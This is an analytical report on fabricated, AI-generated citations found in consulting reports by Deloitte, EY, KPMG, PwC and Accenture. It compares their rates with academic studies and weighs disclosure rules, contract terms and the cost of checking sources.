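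The recommendation for a modular system comes closest to being a conclusion undermined by a false reference. If DEWR rebuilds its software that way, it will be following advice that Deloitte backed with an article that doesn't clearly support it. The advice may still be good, and there is no public evidence that the footnote influenced anyone.

Nobody has linked a particular hiring or retention decision in Newfoundland and Labrador to the invented studies. A link between the promotional reports and a reader's decision would be hard to find even if it existed, because a company that bought AI agents after reading about UBS, or a ministry that asked PwC about Citizen Pulse, would have little reason to say publicly what persuaded it.

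## Whether the cases are isolated or typical of the firms' work

GPTZero considers the cases typical. It called vibe citing "already endemic, even among the major players" in its EY investigation, and wrote of an "industry-wide pattern of LLM abuse" after the PwC case. The firms' own explanation, that somebody missed a check, fits a few isolated lapses better than a widespread problem. Choosing between these views would require knowing what share of the Big Four's reports contain false references, and nobody has published that figure.

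### Six reports out of 3,000

The closest thing to an error rate comes from Stokel-Walker's *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports*. By May 2026, GPTZero had checked more than 3,000 consulting documents. It had found six reports, from various consultancies, that it considered full of fake citations, broken links and contradictory statistics. If all six came from that collection, they make up about 0.2% of it.

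This is a poor estimate for the Big Four. The article doesn't break the 3,000 documents down by firm or year, so some may come from other consultancies or predate ChatGPT. Some may also have no references to check. GPTZero's staff review what the software flags, so the count of six may partly reflect how much they had reviewed by May.

"Full of" is also a strict standard. GPTZero's Edward Tian called EY's guide one of the most egregious reports in the collection. A report with one false reference among forty might not have counted, although GPTZero later wrote up a PwC report in which it found no vibe citations.

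By the end of July GPTZero had published findings on six reports from its automated search: one by EY, one by KPMG and four by PwC. If those are the six that GPTZero had found by May, the search had found no other report that bad. But Stokel-Walker names only EY's, so the matching numbers may be a coincidence.

GPTZero also scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and found hallucinated references in at least 53, or about 1.1%. At that rate, about 33 of 3,000 consulting reports would have at least one. The lower figure for consulting doesn't show that consultants are more careful than AI researchers, because the NeurIPS count includes papers with a single hallucinated reference, while the consulting count includes only very bad reports.

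### What outsiders cannot check

GPTZero releases its findings one report at a time, partly so that individual examples don't get overlooked. This makes each case easier to examine, but readers see only the reports GPTZero has picked and none of the ones without errors.

The Deloitte cases came to light differently, after two governments published the reports they had paid for. A welfare law specialist read one and a local journalist read the other. A company that buys a market study usually keeps it private, so neither GPTZero nor an academic can check its footnotes.

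It isn't clear whether confidential work is better or worse than published work. A free brochure may have no careful readers, while a paying client has a contract and a reason to read closely. Even so, staff at DEWR, a paying client, looked at the footnotes before delivery and didn't notice the invented books. The closest thing to a survey of client work is the Australian Department of Finance's letter to every agency that had recently hired Deloitte, and its results depended on the agencies knowing what they had received.

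The cases can't be used to rank the firms. Deloitte produced both of the commissioned reports among them, but it is also the largest of the four firms, and its clients happened to publish the reports. EY's government reports might contain fewer errors than Deloitte's, or nobody may have checked them.

### Accenture

GPTZero's next consulting case after PwC was Accenture, a rival to the Big Four but not one of them. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) describes three papers:

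| Paper | Published by | Citations | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy paper on AI in African agriculture, 2025 | Accenture's African arm and IE University in Spain | 89 | 15 |
| *ContextEcho*, 2026 | Accenture researchers, on a preprint site | 102 | 7 |
| *Authenticity Debt*, 2026 | Accenture researchers, on a preprint site | 54 | 9 |

Only the first is an official Accenture publication. The headline's "31 fake citations" has the same flaw as the "40 fake titles" in the KPMG case, since some of the cited works may well be real. Tech Times UK says so itself further down the page.

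The agriculture paper also has faults that changing a title would not fix. It states that predictive AI raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%. According to GPTZero, the study it cites was about cocoa growing in Africa.

Accenture told the *Financial Times* that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. It promised to correct and republish the paper. A co-founder of GPTZero disagreed, saying that the great majority of the errors fit the pattern of AI hallucination, according to *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a summary of the *Financial Times* story by the Chinese news service 中新经纬. In September Accenture had been appointed to independently assess the safety of Anthropic's AI models.

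Accenture's denial is hard to evaluate without knowing its reasons. Deloitte Australia also gave a human explanation at first, that citations had been poorly transcribed, and eleven days later admitted that AI had been used. That is a reason to ask Accenture for details, but it isn't evidence that Accenture is wrong.

The problem extends well beyond consulting. GPTZero had earlier identified nine fabricated sources in a report on children's health by a US presidential commission. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York court for incorrect citations in a filing, according to National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*. The firm said its staff had not followed its AI policies, Stokel-Walker reported. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check the citations in a court filing, but nobody has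 that job when a consultancy publishes a white paper, so a list of known cases will tend to make lawyers look worse than consultants.

### Rates in academic papers

Researchers have measured false references far more thoroughly in academic papers than in consulting. The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives.

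They looked up each title in two large databases of academic work, removed references that were probably not academic, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Any such test fails to match some real references, because a title is garbled or a book is obscure. The researchers therefore measured how often references went unmatched before language models were in wide use and counted only the excess since then, without calling any single unmatched reference a hallucination.

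By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, an archive for biology, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and reported a much lower rate in a letter in *The Lancet*. One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

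| Collection | What counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN, August 2025 | References | 1.91% | Zhao and colleagues |
| arXiv, August 2025 | References | 0.39% | Zhao and colleagues |
| PubMed Central, August 2025 | References | 0.27% | Zhao and colleagues |
| bioRxiv, August 2025 | References | 0.21% | Zhao and colleagues |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 | Papers with at least one | 0.36% | Retraction Watch |
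| NeurIPS 2025 | Papers with at least one | 1.1% | Fortune |
| Consulting documents, to May 2026 | Reports "full of" errors | 0.2% | Stokel-Walker |

Raconteur reported the *Lancet* result as 56.9 papers in every 10,000, but one in 277 is about 36 in every 10,000. The larger number is probably the rate of fabricated references, since a paper can have several.

Both studies cover papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but their estimates of how many references are fabricated differ widely. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 per affected paper, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The average paper in the study had about 39 references that the team could verify. If one paper in 277 is affected, roughly one reference in 7,600 is fabricated (277 × 39 ÷ 1.4). Zhao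 and colleagues' rate is 0.27%, or one in 370, which is about twenty times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team left out. Topaz's team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of them (HealthDay, 2026). An invented article has no identifier of its own, so many of the worst references may have been among those excluded. Zhao and colleagues' method could err the other way. If authors began citing more real works that the databases don't cover, the method would count those as hallucinations too.

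The consulting cases have a far higher rate of false references. GPTZero flagged 59% of the references in EY's list, 13% of the citations in Deloitte's Australian report and 13% across the three Accenture papers. But people singled out these reports because they were bad, so the comparison is weak evidence about consultants in general.

### Many papers with a few errors

The spread of the errors is more useful than the average for judging whether the known cases are typical. Zhao and colleagues found that the errors were spread across many authors rather than confined to a few who produced very bad papers. On arXiv, an archive for physics, mathematics and computing, the share of papers with some of their references unmatched, but no more than a tenth, rose by 3.6 percentage points between 2020 and 2025. The share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

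For every additional very bad paper on arXiv, there were about 35 additional papers with a few bad references. The ratio was about 4 to 1 on SSRN, 8 to 1 on bioRxiv and 79 to 1 on PubMed Central. If consulting reports follow a similar pattern, EY's guide is an extreme case, and there are a larger number of reports with one or two false references that newspapers would not cover. PwC's reports, where fewer than one reference in twenty was a vibe citation, may be more typical.

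That guess is based on a different industry. Consultants have designers, editors and partners who check a report before release, while an academic working alone on a preprint has none of these. Still, the guess seems more likely to me than either that the known cases are the only ones or that most Big Four reports are like EY's.

Hallucinated references that named real researchers also tended to name prominent ones, with 69% more publications than the researchers named in a matched sample of real references. Deloitte's false references likewise named established specialists such as Lisa Burton Crawford and Gail Tomblin Murphy. Authors who cited nonexistent works had published much less than their peers, and larger teams made fewer such errors. EY, by contrast, credited its guide to experienced staff, two partners and a senior manager, although the people named on a consulting report may not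 be the ones who compiled the references.

### The baseline before AI

The academic evidence suggests that references to invented works were less common before AI. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. In the *Lancet* study, only one in 2,828 papers from 2023 had a fabricated reference, and many papers from that year were probably written before their authors had tried a chatbot.

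The evidence on altered references is inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues deliberately ignored small errors in spelling and formatting, which people and ordinary software have long made. Toby Murray, a reviewer for a computer security conference, complained in May 2026 that checkers were flagging minor errors as possible hallucinations "when the cause is entirely unclear", according to Tech Times UK. He pointed out that Google Scholar's citation generator also makes mistakes.

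Neither study checked whether the cited works supported the claims. Unsupported citations were the main fault in PwC's reports and a large one in KPMG's, but older consulting reports could have had just as many. Testing this would require checking Big Four reports from, say, 2019 in the same way as the PwC and KPMG reports.

### How often reviewers miss false references

Academic publishing offers a test of the human checking that the firms rely on, since editors and expert reviewers read papers before publication.

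Moderation and peer review don't catch hallucinated references very well. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and estimated that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. ArXiv's moderators reject papers with false references at a higher rate than other papers, but about 79% of such references still get past them. Three to five reviewers had missed each of the hallucinations that GPTZero found in papers under review at ICLR.

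These peer reviewers were judging the research, and few of them would have thought it their job to look up every reference. A consultancy could assign someone to do that. But a partner who reads a draft for its argument will probably miss an invented book with a plausible title, much as a peer reviewer would. So when a firm says that staff reviewed a report, it matters whether they checked the references.

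### What the firms ask of their staff

Accenture is the clearest example of a firm pressing its staff to use AI. According to 中新经纬, the company has created AI training courses and considers AI use in promotion decisions. In 2025, a round of layoffs at the company mainly targeted staff who could not be retrained to use AI.

The evidence about the Big Four is thinner. The article *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations* links to a story headlined "PwC will say goodbye to staff who aren't convinced about AI". EY said in October 2025 that its AI-related revenue had grown by 30% in a year and that 15,000 employees had worked on AI projects for clients, according to National Technology News. Those figures show how much EY wants to sell AI, but they don't show that it presses its own staff to write with it.

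This suggests that a firm can easily count how often an employee uses an AI tool but not how many references the employee looked up, though it does not show that anyone was told to skip a check.

The timing of the cases gives the incentives argument mixed support. Deloitte Australia's staff used AI on the citations at the end of the project, when DEWR was expecting the report within days, so they may have cut corners. But EY had months between the date on its guide and publication, which was enough time to check 27 links.

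### Audits and tax work

All eight Big Four reports were consulting work or marketing. None was an audit opinion or tax advice, which matter more to the firms' reputations and, in the case of audits, to investors.

Gaetano (2026), in *False info, real problems*, a September article in a trade magazine for accountants, describes hallucinations as "untamed by even the world's largest accounting firms". There is no public case in which a Big Four audit went wrong because of an invented source, but this is limited reassurance because outsiders never see the audit file. An auditor's evidence is mostly the client's invoices, contracts and bank records, which neither GPTZero nor an academic could have checked for errors.

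Regulators can inspect audit files, so they are better placed to find such errors. The Financial Reporting Council's 2025 warning, however, was about the Big Four's poor monitoring of how AI affected their audits. If the regulator was right, the firms could not have said whether AI was making their audits better or worse.

AI errors in audits would probably be different, because an audit file has few academic references for a model to invent. A model could still misstate an accounting rule or summarise a contract wrongly, as Deloitte's tool apparently did with the Amato case, and such mistakes are harder to spot than a reference to a book that does not exist.

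### How long the errors took to come out

| Report | Published | Errors reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | 4 July 2025 (date on the report) | 22 August 2025 | 49 days |
| EY Canada | 8 December 2025 | 14 May 2026 | 157 days |
| Deloitte Canada | 29 May 2025 | 22 November 2025 | 177 days |
| KPMG International | 28 October 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 227 days |
| PwC Middle East, *Agentic AI* | October 2024 | 29 July 2026 | About 21 months |
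| Accenture, agriculture paper | 2025 | 4 November 2026 | At least 10 months |

The date for PwC is the publication date of The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). The date for Deloitte Australia is the day a journalist sent the errors to DEWR.

A person who knew the subject made the fastest discovery. GPTZero's discoveries were slower, but it set up its automated search only a few months before May 2026, so some of the delay is the time before anyone was looking. Later cases may be discovered sooner. But the table includes only errors that somebody has found. Reports from 2024 and 2025 whose errors are still undiscovered have already gone undetected for longer than most of those in the table, and counting them would raise the average delay.

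### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Because of these delays, the cases are mostly evidence about old models. Only Deloitte Australia has named its models, and its in-house platform ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other Big Four reports date from October 2024 to early or mid-2026, and staff may not have used the newest models available.

*AI-assisted peer review* summarises a test by Walters and Wilder of 636 citations in literature reviews written by two early ChatGPT models. GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its citations, and the newer GPT-4 made up 18%. Among the citations of real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantial errors. Deloitte still had a GPT-3.5 model on its platform in the middle of 2025, although its staff may have used a different model for the citations.

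Models have improved, but the number of false references in print has not yet fallen. The *Lancet* figures were still rising in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. The most likely reason is that people use the models for far more references than they used to. A model that errs a third as often will still produce more errors if people ask it for ten times as many citations and check no more of them than before.

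Zhao and colleagues also suggest that AI search and research agents made invented references more common by making references easier to add, since these tools find and insert citations without being asked for each one. Researchers were already using ChatGPT as a writing aid by early 2023, but the steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out.

A few of the consulting documents are recent enough to give some evidence about 2026. PwC's mobility report had one vibe citation among 37 references, and the two Accenture preprints had 16 flagged citations among 156. Both shares are lower than EY's, but three documents by different authors can't establish a trend. A report a consultant writes today with the latest model might have far fewer errors. Judging by the delays so far, we may not find out until well into 2027.

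## Disclosure rules, contract terms and source checks

Since the Deloitte cases, officials in Australia and in Newfoundland and Labrador have mainly changed the rules on what consultants must tell clients about AI. They have done less about who checks the sources, and nobody checked them properly in any of the five cases.

### Rules that existed before the errors came out

The Australian government already had general powers over Deloitte's conduct. The duty to report "significant events" dates from May 2023. The Supplier Code of Conduct took effect on 1 July 2024 and binds suppliers, their staff and their subcontractors. According to the Department of Finance, if a supplier breaches the code, an agency can cancel its contract, exclude it from a tender or order it to fix the problem.

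On 17 March 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which guides federal agencies on technology, published model contract clauses specifically about AI. AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), written by the government's own lawyers, recommends them for cases such as a consultant using AI to prepare a report. The clauses are binding only if an agency includes them in a contract. The supplier must then get the agency's approval before using AI, check that the output is accurate and keep detailed records.

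DEWR had signed its contract with Deloitte three months earlier. It could have added the clauses when the two sides varied the order on 10 June 2025 (Deloitte, 2025), but there is no sign that it did. In *Urgent response requested*, Rishniw (2025) asked for the final instalment back, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's breach of its own internal policy. If the contract had required approval for every use of AI, she would probably have cited that too.

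In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador's AI policy also predates the errors, but the province had no AI terms in its 2023 contract with Deloitte.

### What changed from November 2025

On 12 November 2025, less than six weeks after DEWR published the corrected report, the Australian government released an AI plan for the public service. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Trust*, the part of the plan that covers suppliers, promised two changes. Firms on two government-wide supplier panels, including the one through which DEWR hired Deloitte, would have to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. New clauses for other federal contracts would make consultants "fully responsible" for their work whether or not they used AI. The agency's *Appendix A* set deadlines of the end of 2025 for the panels and early 2026 for the other contracts.

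The Department of Finance put the panel rules into its template for requesting quotes, *Schedule 5* (2025), in which an agency either consents to the use of AI or bans it. If the agency consents, the supplier must name each system and describe its purpose, how heavily staff will use it, what government data will go into it and who will oversee it. An email to panel suppliers, the department's *FOI 25-26/174*, describes matching contract terms. Under these terms, a consultant allowed to use AI may use only approved systems, and must check their output and keep detailed records.

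These terms would cover a repeat of the DEWR job. Federal departments must use the panel for most consulting, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel User Guide* (2025), and Finance can suspend or remove a firm that breaches the panel agreement. However, the template's instructions state that agencies "must" choose one of the two AI options, while a note on its first page states that using the template is not mandatory.

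| Rule | Date | Whom it binds | Penalty or power | Link to the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier Code of Conduct | 1 July 2024 | Federal suppliers, their staff and subcontractors | Remedial work, cancellation or exclusion from a tender | Older than the cases, but Finance investigated Deloitte under it |
| DTA model clauses | 17 March 2025 | Suppliers whose contracts include them | Depends on the contract | Older than the cases |
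| AI terms for panel consultants | November and December 2025 | Consultants on the federal panel | Suspension or removal from the panel | None documented |
| Revised federal procurement rules | 17 November 2025 | Officials who choose suppliers | A firm's ethical conduct counts when it bids | None documented |
| Newfoundland and Labrador contract terms | 2 December 2025 | Bidders for provincial work | The province can refuse or audit a use of AI | Followed a review that the premier requested after the Deloitte story |

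The federal changes may be a response to Deloitte's errors, but neither the DTA's section on suppliers nor Finance's email mentions the firm. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* covered the changes and the errors together, but the minister it quoted, Katy Gallagher, said only that the clauses were about transparency. The DTA had also published its optional clauses five months before the errors became public, so the government was already moving in this direction.

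Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* describes later guidance, from March and April 2026, on how the department's own staff and contractors should use tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Under the UK government's *PPN 017*, officials "may wish to require" suppliers to declare their use of AI, but officials don't have to ask.

Private clients can write similar terms into their contracts. *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, compares two clauses. One lets the supplier choose its own tools and disclaims any promise of error-free work. The other bans AI unless the customer consents in writing, and keeps the supplier fully responsible for whatever it delivers.

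### Guidance for accountants

Professional rules have had little effect in these cases because the work was consulting and marketing. The Financial Reporting Council's 2025 warning was about audits, and the accounting regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador had no jurisdiction over Deloitte's consultants.

Individual accountants have offered advice that binds nobody. Ghani, writing in August 2026 in the magazine of ACCA, a global accounting body, listed six minimum checks for reports written with AI:

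- standard prompts
- approved tools
- labels that separate AI text from human text
- performance measures and confidence levels for the output
- manual checks of inputs and sources
- a review of whether the figures make sense

The last two matter most here. Deloitte's staff used an approved tool, the firm's own MyAssist, and the errors got through anyway. A review of the figures should have caught EY's two versions of the US$200 billion, as Ghani points out, and a manual check of sources would have caught the invented books. He also cites a recent publication by COSO, an American body that issues guidance on internal controls, which calls for extra controls on generative AI. (Ghani's own article attributes an estimate of US$67 billion in losses from hallucinations to "multiple studies" and names none of them.)

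Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That standard is sensible for prose and calculations but may be too lenient for references, because a reviewer would normally assume that the sources an intern cites exist.

### Telling the client

Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about its use of AI, and according to Rishniw, the firm acknowledged that staff had not followed it. A contract term requiring disclosure would have made this failure a breach of contract and strengthened DEWR's position afterwards, but it would not have helped anyone find a false footnote.

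Had Finance's new form been in place, Deloitte could have filled it in honestly without telling DEWR anything about the footnotes. The form gives "drafting support" as an example of a purpose, and Deloitte could have written that. Suppliers also submit the form with their quote, but Deloitte's staff used AI on the citations about six months into the job.

The requirement to use only approved systems might not have helped either. DEWR had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing code, and a loosely worded approval of "ChatGPT" could have covered the citations as well. *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, advises agencies to decide whether they are approving a system in general or each use of it. Approving each use is safer but could delay a large project.

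The new term also requires suppliers to check the output. Deloitte told Finance that its staff had already done this but missed some errors. According to Mallesons, a supplier probably can't guarantee that an AI system is accurate, but it can check the report it hands over.

Better records might have shown how the Crawford books got into the footnotes, including whether they were on the source list that staff gave the tool. According to Mallesons, however, the DTA's model clauses require the supplier to hand over its records only while it is still using AI on the job. The journalist's questions arrived seven weeks after the date on the final report, so an agency that had copied the clauses unchanged might have had no right to see the records by then.

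The best argument for disclosure is that it could have made DEWR suspicious. An official there was already going through the web links on 1 July. If the official had known a chatbot had completed the citations, searching for a few of the books would have been an obvious next step.

### Payment, signatures and software

DEWR's contract made the last instalment depend on professional quality, which is how the department got A$97,587.11 back. But DEWR had already accepted and paid for the report, and asked for the money only after an academic had found the errors. Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte in eight instalments, Fortune reported, and the false references in that report became public almost six months after publication.

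The condition would work better if the client withheld the last payment until someone had checked the references. Finance's user guide recommends tying payments to stages of the work, so an agency could make that check one of the stages.

Requiring a named person to sign for the sources would address the risk that everyone on a team assumes somebody else has checked them. Finance's template doesn't require this, but it does let an agency make a consultant's key staff sign acknowledgements about confidentiality, security and "other relevant matters". There is no obvious reason why those matters couldn't include sources.

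People can also sign an assurance without checking the work. Deloitte's revised report still had citation errors, although Rishniw had asked for a "personal assurance" that the firm would verify it. The wording of a sign-off therefore matters, because it is harder to bluff when writing "I opened this source and found the claim on page 240" than when confirming that "appropriate quality processes" took place.

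Reference-checking software is the easiest of the four remedies to repeat, and a firm can run it on every draft. A person still has to review the references it flags and read the sources for those it passes.

| Fault | Telling the client about AI | Payment conditional on quality | Named person who opens each source | Reference checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's invented books and studies | Might prompt a check | Refund afterwards, if the contract allows it | Would catch | Would catch most |
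| The quotation invented for Justice Davies | Might prompt a check | Refund afterwards | Would catch | Would miss the quotation |
| EY's missing articles | No client | No client | Would catch | Would catch most |
| KPMG's altered titles | No client | No client | Would catch | Would catch many |
| KPMG's and PwC's unsupported claims | No client | No client | Would catch if the person reads the source | Would miss |

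The third remedy looks best in this table partly because it assumes that the person does the job. A firm would do well to combine it with the software, which would leave the signatory more time to read.

### What a manual check would have cost

GPTZero counted 141 citations in Deloitte's Australian report. Assuming each one takes five minutes to look up, checking them all would take just under 12 hours. At an assumed rate of A$300 an hour, that would cost A$3,525, or 0.8% of the A$440,000 fee. At twice the time and twice the rate, the check would still cost only about 3% of the fee.

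Checking whether each source supports the claim takes longer. The times below are also assumptions.

| Check | Time per citation | Total hours | Cost | Share of fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | 5 minutes | 11.75 | A$3,525 | 0.8% |
| Does it support the claim? | 30 minutes | 70.5 | A$21,150 | 4.8% |
| The same, for difficult sources | 60 minutes | 141 | A$42,300 | 9.6% |

A junior employee who knows nothing about welfare law can check whether a book exists by searching a library catalogue and the publisher's website, and will nearly always get a clear answer. Checking whether the book supports a sentence requires someone to obtain the text, find the relevant passage, and understand both the passage and the sentence. Even then people may disagree, as Deloitte and the journalist did over Terry Carney's article.

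Most of PwC's errors were of this second kind. An existence check would have flagged the invented study of Riyadh's air and a handful of other references. It would have passed the homepages that PwC cited for governments' use of Citizen Pulse, such as Denmark's public services portal, because those sites exist. It would also have passed the International Energy Agency report that PwC cited for China's "almost 13m" chargers, and only someone who opened the report would have seen that it gives a different number.

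Still, the worst failures probably take less than thirty minutes to catch. A reviewer can often see quickly that a source doesn't support a claim, even though confirming that it does can be slow. A search for "Citizen Pulse" on the four cited pages would have found nothing. KPMG's staff could also have searched their sources for "agent". A sensible reviewer would start with searches like these and save the careful reading for claims that a client might act on.

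### Formalities, small refunds and free reports

One objection is that disclosure will become a formality. Mallesons thinks agencies can safely assume that many suppliers use AI, and if nearly every bidder ticks "yes", the answer is of little use. The sitewide AI notice in the footer of PwC's website is an example of how disclosure can become routine. Extra reporting also takes staff time for both agencies and suppliers and may raise prices, as the law firm Lander & Rogers warned about the government's plan.

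The objection is right about yes-or-no questions but weaker when the question is specific. Finance's template lists the risks of a bidder's proposed use of AI as a criterion for judging quotes, and what the bidder writes can become part of the contract. An agency could therefore ask who will look up the references, prefer the bidder with the better answer, and hold that bidder to it.

The alternative is to ban AI, but that would be hard to enforce. Senator O'Neill wanted clients to check that consultants weren't using it, but the available detectors are too unreliable to prove that a firm broke the ban. Finance's user guide warns agencies that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive, so many will probably choose consent instead.

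Refunds are a weak deterrent relative to the firms' income. Federal agencies awarded Deloitte 349 contracts worth A$336.4 million in 2024–25, according to the Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026). Deloitte's refund to DEWR was about A$1 for every A$3,400 of that total.

For the team writing the report, though, it is more relevant that the A$97,587 refund was almost 28 times the A$3,525 that an existence check would have cost. On the refund alone, the check would pay for itself if the chance of having to return the money were above 3.6% (3,525 ÷ 97,587). So few reports had been caught before August 2025 that a consultant might reasonably have put the chance lower. Refunds of this size therefore probably won't persuade a firm to check every report unless clients start checking references more often.

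Losing access to government work would hurt far more. During its year off the panel, the research company McNair yellowSquares tightened its data checks and introduced spot checks by supervisors, according to the Department of Finance. An employee there had acted outside company policy, and Deloitte gave a similar explanation for its own errors. No public record shows that Finance suspended Deloitte.

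It is also hard to tell whether agencies quietly gave Deloitte less work. Finance's briefing has one table for all contracts with large consulting firms and another for consultancy contracts only, but the figures for the latest half-year are identical in both. That looks like a copying mistake, because the briefing's front page gives a much higher total for the Big Four.

In November 2025 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published a draft policy under which agencies could consult a register of seriously underperforming suppliers before choosing a supplier. The draft covers digital contracts that are worth more than A$4 million or are strategically significant, so Deloitte's A$440,000 review would have been covered only if it was considered strategically significant. The DTA also asked whether to extend the policy to other kinds of contract.

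None of these penalties applies to a promotional report, because no client has paid for it. That leaves enforcement to the firms themselves and to outsiders such as GPTZero, which makes this the hardest objection to answer.

The firms don't need a client's permission to check the reports they publish themselves. At five minutes per reference, checking EY's 27 references would have taken two and a quarter hours, and checking the 72 in three of PwC's reports would have taken six. A government choosing a consultant could also ask how the firm checks its published research, since those reports help it win work.

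KPMG could also have checked its case studies with the organisations they described, as the *Financial Times* later did. Emailing each one before publication would have taken almost no effort.
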